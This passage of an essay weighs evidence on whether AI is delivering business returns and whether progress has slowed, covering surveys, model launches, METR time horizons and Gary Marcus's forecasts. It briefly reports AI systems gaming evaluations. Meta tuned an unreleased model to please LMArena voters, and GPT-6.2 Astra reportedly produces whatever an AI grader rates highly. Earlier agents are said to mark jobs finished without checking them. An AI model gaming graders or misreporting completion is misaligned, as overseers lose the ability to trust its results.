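Competition that passes savings on to customers can explain missing profits much better than missing productivity. A firm that cuts its prices still does more work with the same staff, or the same work with fewer. Its managers should notice, yet 89% of the executives in the four-country survey saw no change in sales per employee. Falling prices may hide some gains from managers who think about sales in money, because they can cancel out an increase in volume, but they seem unlikely to hide most of the gains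 at nearly nine firms in ten. None of these studies measured prices or the quality of what firms sold, so nobody can say how much customers have gained.

### Developers' revenue and customers' spending

Critics of the studies that found little return often point to the steep rise in revenue at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that customers would not keep spending more on something useless. This argument has some merit, especially where a customer has had time to judge the product and renews. But a developer's revenue only measures what its customers spend. Firms may buy because competitors are buying, or because they expect benefits that haven't arrived, and much of the money comes from individuals whose private use has nothing to do with business productivity. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, most respondents planned to spend more on AI, although only 37% could point to any effect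 on profit. About a fifth said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their use.

Companies' decisions not to buy software are better evidence of value. Nearly a third of McKinsey's 2026 respondents said their organisation had decided against purchasing at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with AI coding agents. A company could calculate how much it saved this way, if its own version works and it counts the cost of maintaining it.

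Most firms spend so little on AI that a benefit too small for any survey to detect could cover the cost. The median firm surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $35,000 in 2026, and the median firm's revenue was $46 million. These may not be the same firm, but as a rough guide the spending comes to less than 0.1% of revenue, so a benefit worth 0.1% of revenue would cover it. The finding that 89% of firms saw no effect on productivity therefore means that AI had not become important to their business, not that they lost money on it.

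### The technology or its adoption

Light use clearly explains part of the low return, and at this level of use even a very good model could not transform a company. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and employees reported about 1.8 hours. If AI halves the time a task would otherwise take, 1.8 hours of use saves another 1.8 hours, or about 4.5% of a 40-hour week. More realistic savings on each task would give less.

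But people may use AI for less than two hours a week because it isn't good enough for the rest of their work. Controlled experiments have found large gains on particular tasks, such as customer support and writing, but firms can't get those gains on tasks the models do badly. Among the firms in the finance executives' survey that had not invested in AI, 42% said the technology was too immature and nearly as many, 36%, said their staff weren't trained to use it. These respondents had little experience with the tools, however.

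The NANDA interviews contain some useful evidence despite the problems with the 95% figure. Fortune's follow-up article attributes the failures to a "learning gap", meaning that people and organisations did not know how to use the tools. Challapally and colleagues use the phrase mainly for a fault in the tools, which don't retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. When they asked about barriers to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about the quality of the models' output second. For quick tasks such as emails, 70% of users preferred AI to a junior colleague, but 90% preferred the human for projects lasting weeks.

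That preference fits the memory lapses of Andon Labs' shop agents, which better software around the model seems to have reduced. One of the interviews also shows how much that software can matter. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT. The vendor said that both used the same underlying technology, but its tool produced rigid summaries, whereas with ChatGPT she could keep asking for changes until the draft was right. If the vendor's claim is true, the failed purchase isn't evidence against the model, since the same model succeeded in a different product. She still wouldn't trust ChatGPT with high-stakes contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

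Models improved greatly between the summers of 2025 and 2026, on tests as different as olympiad proofs and unfamiliar games, but McKinsey's figure for the share of organisations with a profit effect from AI did not change. If weak models had been the main obstacle, that share should have begun to rise. One explanation is that companies are slow to change how they work. Skeptics would offer another, that the tests measure abilities most businesses don't need rather than the reliability and memory they need. The flat share is consistent with both explanations, and a year may be too short to support either.

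An experiment could test whether the technology or a lack of reorganisation is holding back returns. A large company could randomly assign offices to get the newest model with no other change, a redesigned way of working with last year's model, both, or neither, and compare output and costs after two years. A large improvement from the newest model alone would show that the technology had been the obstacle, while an improvement only when it was combined with the redesign would show that the obstacle had been the lack of reorganisation.

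Even if the need to reorganise explained the low returns, the most ambitious forecasts would still be in some doubt. A company can hire a capable person without first rebuilding its procedures, because the new employee learns how the place works, remembers corrections and asks when something is unclear. AI that could replace half of entry-level office workers, as Amodei suggested, would need to fit in almost as easily. Firms had to reorganise around the systems of 2025, which is some evidence that those systems were still tools, however useful, and not yet substitutes for staff.

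## Model launches that fell short of expectations

Between November 2024 and August 2025, journalists reported that several unfinished models had disappointed the companies building them, and then OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out to cool receptions. Skeptics saw this as evidence of a slowdown, and Marcus took it as proof that making models bigger had stopped working.

### Unfinished models in November 2024

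TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) relayed a story from The Information about OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion. Employees who tested Orion found that it improved on existing models by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be reliably better at coding. OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

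Four days later Bloomberg reported similar trouble at three companies, in an article that TechCentral republished. Orion had missed OpenAI's target, and Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better on tests than its predecessor, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Hu and Tong (2024) reported that week that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

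Marcus wrote in *CONFIRMED* that language models had "indeed reached a point of diminishing returns", as he had argued since April. He thought the financial bubble might burst quickly.

These reports relied mostly on anonymous sources and gave no scores. They also compared the models with what the companies had hoped for, which outsiders couldn't know. Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that the test is whether models do worse than the known scaling laws predict. The remark about Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to making this comparison, because it sets the model's gain against the gain expected from its size, but it came from one unnamed person.

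Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with Marcus that scaling laws are only "empirical regularities", but said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain. Meanwhile, the companies were putting more computing power into reasoning. Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown, who worked on o1, as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger. Poker is a narrow case, but the result helps explain why a company might stop spending most of its money on making models bigger.

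### GPT-4.5

In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5. According to Fortune (2025), it would be OpenAI's last model that didn't reason before answering. Marcus inferred that OpenAI could not improve Orion any further and did not dare to call it GPT-5.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) promised the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", with broader knowledge and fewer invented facts. Altman was more cautious. He called it "a giant, expensive model", as Zvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, quotes him, and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). OpenAI published these scores, in per cent, next to those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

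| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15 |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Maths contest (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 had far more knowledge than either of the other models, but it was well behind a small model trained to reason on maths and coding. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, reports that it scored 45% on an independent coding test, about twice GPT-4o's 23%, but that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% even with its reasoning mode off.

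Marcus called the model "mostly a nothing burger" in *Hot take*, on the day of the launch, and said it had probably been meant to be GPT-5. The same day, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called it "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" in an interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published as *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*. Chen said the model performed as OpenAI had predicted from its earlier models, and that returns were the same as before.

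Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, but an outsider's calculation supports him. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute (computing power) as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute, using eight language models of different sizes that Meta released within eight months, and extended the trend to GPT-4.5. The model scored as well as the trend predicted or slightly better. The calculation assumes that the trend in Meta's models also applies to OpenAI's.

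Chen and Marcus could both be partly right. If a tenfold increase in pre-training produced the usual gain, the scaling law had held, but the gain was small for the resources used compared with the gains from reasoning. OpenAI said it was considering whether to keep selling developers access to GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

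### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, still in training. Meta advertised Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by user votes. But Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that it did not release, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, unlike the version people could download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. When they ranked the public version, it came 32nd. Meta denied an accusation that it had trained the Llama 4 models on test questions,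 and blamed the uneven results that users reported on technical problems in setting the models up. It later postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

The dispute is better evidence about LMArena's ranking than about language models. Peter Wildeford (2025), in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, compares LMArena's voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. He thinks they ask questions that any recent model can handle, so they can't distinguish a good model from a great one, and a long, friendly answer may be enough to win their vote.

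In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus lists Llama 4 among models that had "underwhelmed". Llama 4 did underwhelm, but Google and Anthropic had better models at the time, built by the same general method. Llama 4's weakness therefore probably reflects Meta's work more than the paradigm.

### GPT-5

OpenAI set much higher expectations for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI. Just before the launch he posted an image of the Death Star from a Star Wars film, and at the event on 7 August he said that using GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

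According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's existing models on several coding tests, barely beat Claude Opus 4.1 on another, and did much worse than xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that processing a million tokens cost $3.44 with GPT-5, down from $37.50 with GPT-4.

Many users disliked GPT-5. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without warning, and it restored GPT-4o after thousands of people signed a petition. GPT-5 also used a router, software that decides which of several models answers each question. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model could change within a conversation.

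Altman wrote the day after GPT-5's launch that the router had broken for part of the first day, making the model seem much less capable than it was. At a dinner with journalists a week after the launch, he acknowledged that OpenAI had badly mishandled parts of the rollout. Obsolete reports that he also said business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the launch, though outsiders could not check this.

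Marcus concedes that GPT-5 is "not a terrible model" and that it answered several of his first questions correctly. But he complains that it was barely better than Grok 4, released a month earlier, and that it still broke the rules of chess, misread images and invented facts. He calls this "exactly what it means to hit a wall", meaning progress on some dimensions and none on others. He concludes that "pure scaling" will not lead to AGI and recommends neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and representations of the world.

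Newport found the product slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. In The New Yorker, he compared post-training to souping up a Camry, which helps, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". He thinks post-training improves models mainly on specific types of task, which raises test scores without the large practical gains that GPT-3 and GPT-4 brought.

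### Training compute

Marcus and others took GPT-5 as a test of scaling, but OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that pre-training compute grew about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but not from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 calculations, roughly ten times what GPT-4.5 used. Wildeford doubts that OpenAI could have had enough chips for this before the end of 2025.

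Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. This made sense because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a very large number of attempts, and a smaller model can generate many more of them with the same compute.

A smaller model is also cheaper to run, and Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. Altman said OpenAI had mainly aimed for practical usefulness and affordability.

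GPT-5 can't show what a hundredfold increase in pre-training would have done, because OpenAI didn't attempt one. GPT-4.5 is a better test, and it seems to have been roughly on trend. Skeptics can fairly reply that OpenAI would presumably have done more pre-training if it still gave the best return. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), treats the decision not to scale it up further as some evidence that OpenAI expects weaker returns from more pre-training than from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt works on AI safety and takes the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, so he was not inclined to side with Marcus.

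Together, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are decent evidence that pre-training alone had stopped being the best way to improve a model. That supports Marcus's claim about "pure scaling", but not a case against the current paradigm, which also includes reinforcement learning.

### Time horizons

Critics replied that people were comparing GPT-5 with models a few months old, when the natural comparison for a new generation was GPT-4. Ordinary tests are bad at comparing generations because scores cannot go above 100%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, which left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain after the previous gain of 42. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%, a gain of 26 points, with one-fifth as many errors.

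METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring the length of tasks. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose *h* is 2 hours 17 minutes and β is 1. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 34 minutes, and only a third of the time on tasks that take them about four and a half hours. The horizon isn't how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that the model is dependable on tasks of that length.

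These are METR's estimates for three generations of OpenAI's models, as Obsolete and Epoch AI report them:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Gain over previous generation | Months since previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | About 5 minutes | 36 times | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 times | 29 |

Obsolete describes the smaller multiple as a possible relative slowdown, but the gap between releases was also shorter. The earlier 36-fold gain is about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months, while GPT-5's 25-fold gain is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. At the earlier pace, the horizon would have grown about 21-fold in the 29 months before GPT-5, so by this measure GPT-5 was slightly above the earlier trend.

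The difference is too small to mean much. METR's range for GPT-5 is about 1 to 4.5 hours, so the true gain over GPT-4 could be between 11-fold and 50-fold. The figures do show that GPT-5 followed the existing trend. Wildeford had used past models to forecast a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the result fell well inside that range.

A more serious objection is that the time horizon may not measure progress in general. Wildeford notes that formal tests favour well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that reinforcement learning improves models most on those tasks. The horizon could therefore grow on schedule while models improved slowly at messier work, as Newport suspects. METR's trial with experienced developers also showed that a model's ability to pass automatic checks doesn't mean it saves people time.

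### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI later built an index that covers more kinds of test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, even though few models have taken all of them. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A high mark on an easy test raises a model's *C* only a little, and a modest mark on a very hard one can raise it a lot, so old tests on which every model scores 95% don't hide progress.

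GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is arbitrary, and a point does not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. Because the index reduces a model's ability to one number, it hides the unevenness that Marcus complains about, such as a model that solves hard maths problems but loses track of a chessboard. Any contamination in the public benchmarks it combines also affects the scores. The index is most useful for comparing the pace of progress in different periods, provided that the benchmarks keep measuring roughly the same things.

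### Longer timelines after GPT-5

Some people who expect powerful AI changed their minds in August 2025, but for a different reason from the skeptics. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress, such as a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical average of about 210 days, but without a sudden jump.

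He therefore lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He expected full automation to come well after models could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. For models to reach that stage by 2028, the length of tasks they can complete would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double about every 170 days.

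Greenblatt changed his 2033 figure only slightly, so his conclusion was very different from Marcus's. He thought progress had continued at a normal or slightly faster pace, and no longer expected a much faster one. Wildeford also took GPT-5 as evidence against very rapid gains from reinforcement learning, but kept his median forecast for AGI at 2033.

### The measures since August 2025

METR re-estimated its time horizons with a revised set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, making the gain between them about 60-fold instead of 25-fold. A correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Because the estimates depend this much on the choice of tasks, they can't support fine comparisons between generations.

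These revisions are too small to explain the growth since then. In the January table, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, more than three times the figure for GPT-5, which came out six months earlier. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every three and a half months, much faster than Greenblatt had forecast. The eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by the summer of 2025 arrived about half a year late.

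In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then. Single cases of longer tasks provide some evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes how Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help in April 2026, a job that Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer weeks.

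The Epoch Capabilities Index can still measure further gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so GPT-5 launched in the middle of a period of steady and fairly fast growth.

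### What a reception can show

How impressive a launch seems depends on what came just before it. If time horizons double every seven months, a model released 29 months after its predecessor will have a horizon about 18 times as long, while one released four months after a rival will have a horizon only 1.5 times as long. GPT-4 benefited from this effect because most people had only used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which was based on older technology. By August 2025 several companies were releasing new models every few months, so no single release could stand out as much.

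GPT-5's reception also depended on its name as well as its capabilities. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5 because it introduced a new way of working, and Obsolete suggests the same of the model that followed it in December 2024. According to Marcus, a betting market's odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour of GPT-5's launch, but that was a bet on OpenAI's rank among its competitors, not on the speed of progress.

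Altman had promised that GPT-5 would be an expert in anything a user might ask about, and a few simple errors were enough to show that it was not. As Marcus said, investors who had valued OpenAI based on Altman's promises had good reason to reconsider. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion. Two days after the launch he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", but a disappointing product release could not establish that.

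Marcus predicted before the launch that GPT-5 would keep making the kinds of mistakes he had described for years, and it did. But a model exactly on trend would have made those mistakes too, so his correct prediction can't distinguish a slowdown from steady progress. Wildeford's forecast could have done so, because a time horizon of half an hour would have proved it wrong.

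## Whether later successes answer the earlier failures

Newer models do far better on olympiad proofs and ARC-AGI puzzles than the models that skeptics wrote about in 2024 and 2025. The skeptics' critics think this answers their objections. The skeptics reply that developers have fixed the examples but not the underlying fault.

People were already having this argument in 2022. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander wrote that Marcus had published lists of mistakes by OpenAI's GPT models, and that later versions soon stopped making most of them. In a passage Alexander quotes, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but he thought the newer versions still had the same basic fault, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He attributed the gains to the larger amount of human writing in the training data.

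A cognitive model here is an internal picture of how things are and how they change, such as where each piece stands on a chessboard. Marcus has a point, since a system can learn the answers to a list of trick questions without forming one. But if correct answers can't show that the problem is fixed, he needs to explain what evidence could.

### Credit for the software around the model

Marcus now attributes much of the recent progress to conventional software. In a November 2026 interview, he said that nobody simply makes language models bigger any more. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he argues that companies have wrapped their models in ordinary programming since late 2023 but won't admit it, partly because a simple story attracts investors. His 2022 essay saying that deep learning was "hitting a wall" had proposed this kind of hybrid, so critics misread him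 when they treat the title as a forecast that all progress would stop.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which gave some idea of how much software is involved. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, none of which were the model itself. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the model continues.

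That percentage doesn't show which part does the reasoning, because a model's knowledge is stored in its connection strengths, not in lines of code. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. In today's systems, according to Infobae's columnist, who builds them for companies, the model supplies the knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject.

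Until 2025, the columnist's team wrote rules for each case and used the model only to draft text or extract a fact, because a model left to work alone for ten steps lost track of the task. Models would mark a job finished without checking it, or lose information from the middle of a long task, and rules outside the model helped correct these errors. So Marcus is right that such software makes models more reliable.

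Tools and added software can't explain all the progress. Neither of the systems that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used tools. On ARC-AGI-3, scores in the Standard harness, which gave every model the same minimal software, rose steeply within months.

Marcus could answer that the automatic checkers developers use to train these models are also conventional software. But a definition that broad makes almost every current model a hybrid. He could then credit every success to the hybrid design and blame every failure on the language model, unless he said in advance which result would convince him that the network itself had improved.

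### New failures of an old kind

Skeptics also point to new failures that resemble the old ones. Marcus argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a Tufts University study from February 2026 vindicates Apple's puzzle paper. The researchers gave the Tower of Hanoi to vision-language-action models, which are built to control robots. With three blocks, the best of these models succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid with a conventional planner succeeded 95% of the time. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the robot models never did. The hybrid also used almost 100 times less energy.

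Marcus describes the robot models as working fine on small versions of the puzzle, but they scored only 34%. A system that carried out 86% of its moves correctly would get about that score on a seven-move puzzle, and would solve the four-block puzzle, which takes 15 moves, about 10% of the time. The models' complete failure on four blocks is therefore only a little worse than small errors would produce, and the study is better evidence of unreliable moves than of a failure to generalise. The hybrid's success does show that a planner is a good tool for a puzzle with a known method.

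Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is close to automating AI research, so he has no stake in the skeptics' case. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, adding that "we thought those days were behind us". The model also seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

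This resembles the disagreement over the kiwi problem, where critics blamed errors on uncertainty about what the question-setter meant. It also fits the skeptics' view that training on checkable rewards improves models mainly at checkable tasks. Mowshowitz reports his own and other users' impressions, which can't show how often the problem occurs or whether it is worse than in earlier models.

### Whether skeptics keep changing the test

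The political writer Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that there is a long record of forecasts that AI will never do X, "and then it does X". But he concedes to the skeptics that the rapid progress makes the lack of economic growth or job losses more puzzling.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT 6 Astra too good* describes the invention of new tests as a coping mechanism, though a useful one. Replacing a test that every leading model passes is reasonable because it no longer distinguishes between them. The critics' complaint is fair only when someone presents a test as decisive and then dismisses it after a model passes.

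GPT-6 Astra set off a dispute of this kind. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It argues that he helped write a definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

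Marcus agreed on those tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on 30 December 2024, so he did not invent them to deny Astra credit. gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list. An ordinary adult could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of almost any video game within hours. Two require professional skill: writing a legal brief without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

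Forrester has a point about the hardest tasks, because almost no human could do them and a system that fails them could still be as capable as a person. The tasks for ordinary adults are more informative. In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra has since done part of the video-game task by learning unfamiliar games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The bet runs to the end of 2027, and its judge will have a lot of room to interpret words such as "reliably" and "engaging".

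### The forecasting record

Marcus publishes predictions every year and grades them himself. He gave himself seven out of seven for 2024, then asked a critic to check. The critic reversed each prediction and asked whether the original or its opposite was closer to what had happened. The score was 3.25 out of seven:

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Critic's score | Critic's reason |
|---|---|---|
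| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | Mostly true, but the leaders stayed the same |
| No robust solution to invented facts | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest ever |
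| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made huge profits |

The critic accepted that four or even five out of seven would be defensible. Marcus called the exercise uncharitable. He said he had used GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when almost everyone thought it was imminent, and got no credit. His account is supported by a prediction market that in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025. It came out in August 2025. But o1's maths scores show that 2024 did bring a major advance under another name, so Marcus was right about GPT-5 but wrong about the progress he was using it to measure.

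The two also disagreed about what counts as adoption. The critic counted companies trying to use AI, and Marcus replied that a proof of concept is not adoption. The later surveys of business returns found wide use but small effects, so "modest" describes the effects better than it describes the number of users.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that AGI would not arrive that year, although Elon Musk had suggested it might. Marcus (2025) also predicted in *Review of past predictions* that no system would solve more than four of the ten Brundage tasks in 2025.

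These predictions held, but few forecasters had disagreed with the safest ones. A correct prediction is better evidence of a forecaster's skill when informed people disagreed beforehand. Marcus's prediction that AI agents would be unreliable meets that standard better, because technology executives had promised the opposite. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, had forecast a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* found no equivalent of the coding agents for other kinds of work. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu.

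Marcus expected his predictions for 2026 to do less well, because the field had become more open to ideas like his. He again ruled out AGI, for 2026 and 2027, and predicted that home robots would be mostly demonstrations. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the AI bubble peaked. That last prediction looks doubtful, since he admitted in November 2026 that he had misjudged how long investors would keep valuations high.

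In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) includes a section on what surprised him and what he missed eight years earlier. Publishing a list of misses makes it harder for a forecaster to remember only the successes, and critics who tally skeptics' failed predictions could also keep a list of their own misses.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was strong at finding security flaws, but did not release it to the public. Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the test had switched off sandboxing, a protection that isolates a program from the rest of a computer. He added that, in a simplified setting, open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did.

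In one comparison, the security company AISLE showed models short extracts of code containing selected flaws, which is a much easier test than having them search a whole program. A critic pointed out that AISLE gave no false-alarm rate, and that its business depends on harnesses, the software built around models, mattering more than the newest models.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport compares scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, where Mythos got 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 66.6%. He calls the rise solid incremental progress. The failure rate also fell by nearly half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, which would matter to anyone relying on the model to finish a job.

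In May, METR estimated Mythos's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, and that METR had only software tasks and no data at 95% or 99% success. If the success curve has the form METR uses, with β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, 95% of tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of tasks of about ten minutes. These figures illustrate his point but are not measurements of Mythos.

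His objection limits what we can conclude from the 16 hours about replacing workers. It doesn't show that progress is slow, because the curve can move toward longer tasks at every success rate at once. One reader of his post pointed out that a model that succeeds half the time is very valuable if a person checks its work before using it, but disastrous if the work goes straight to a customer.

Marcus also cited the writer Ramez Naam, who placed Mythos roughly on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam saw Claude moving from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, without an overall acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. Even if Naam was right, the trend on that index is steady and fairly fast, so staying on it is evidence against both an acceleration and the claim that progress has hit a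 wall.

In his one checkable forecast, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid remote work AI can do. That summer Mowshowitz reported in *AI #175* that scores had risen sharply with Claude Fable, a related Anthropic model. Fable's result doesn't show whether Marcus was right about Mythos, but it makes it risky to assume that progress was confined to coding and maths.

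Marcus's first response to GPT-6 Astra in September was warmer, though he labelled it very tentative. According to the Physics Forums copy, he called the model impressive and a genuine advance, and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real tasks.

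In 2022 Marcus complained that language models had no such models of the world. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games were simple models of this kind, and the network wrote them without a programmer supplying the notation. By Marcus's criterion, at least one system has partly overcome the fault. He can still credit the success to the use of symbols, which he has long recommended, but he can't maintain that models trained in the current paradigm are unable to form these representations. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably they do this and in how many kinds of task.

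Gary Marcus had already softened his view of the technology's value. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that language models were useful but a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). The newer results do less to weaken the position of LeCun, who was still dismissing the industry's bet on language models in April 2026, because success at maths or simple games doesn't test whether a system understands the physical world.

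### Telling practice from general improvement

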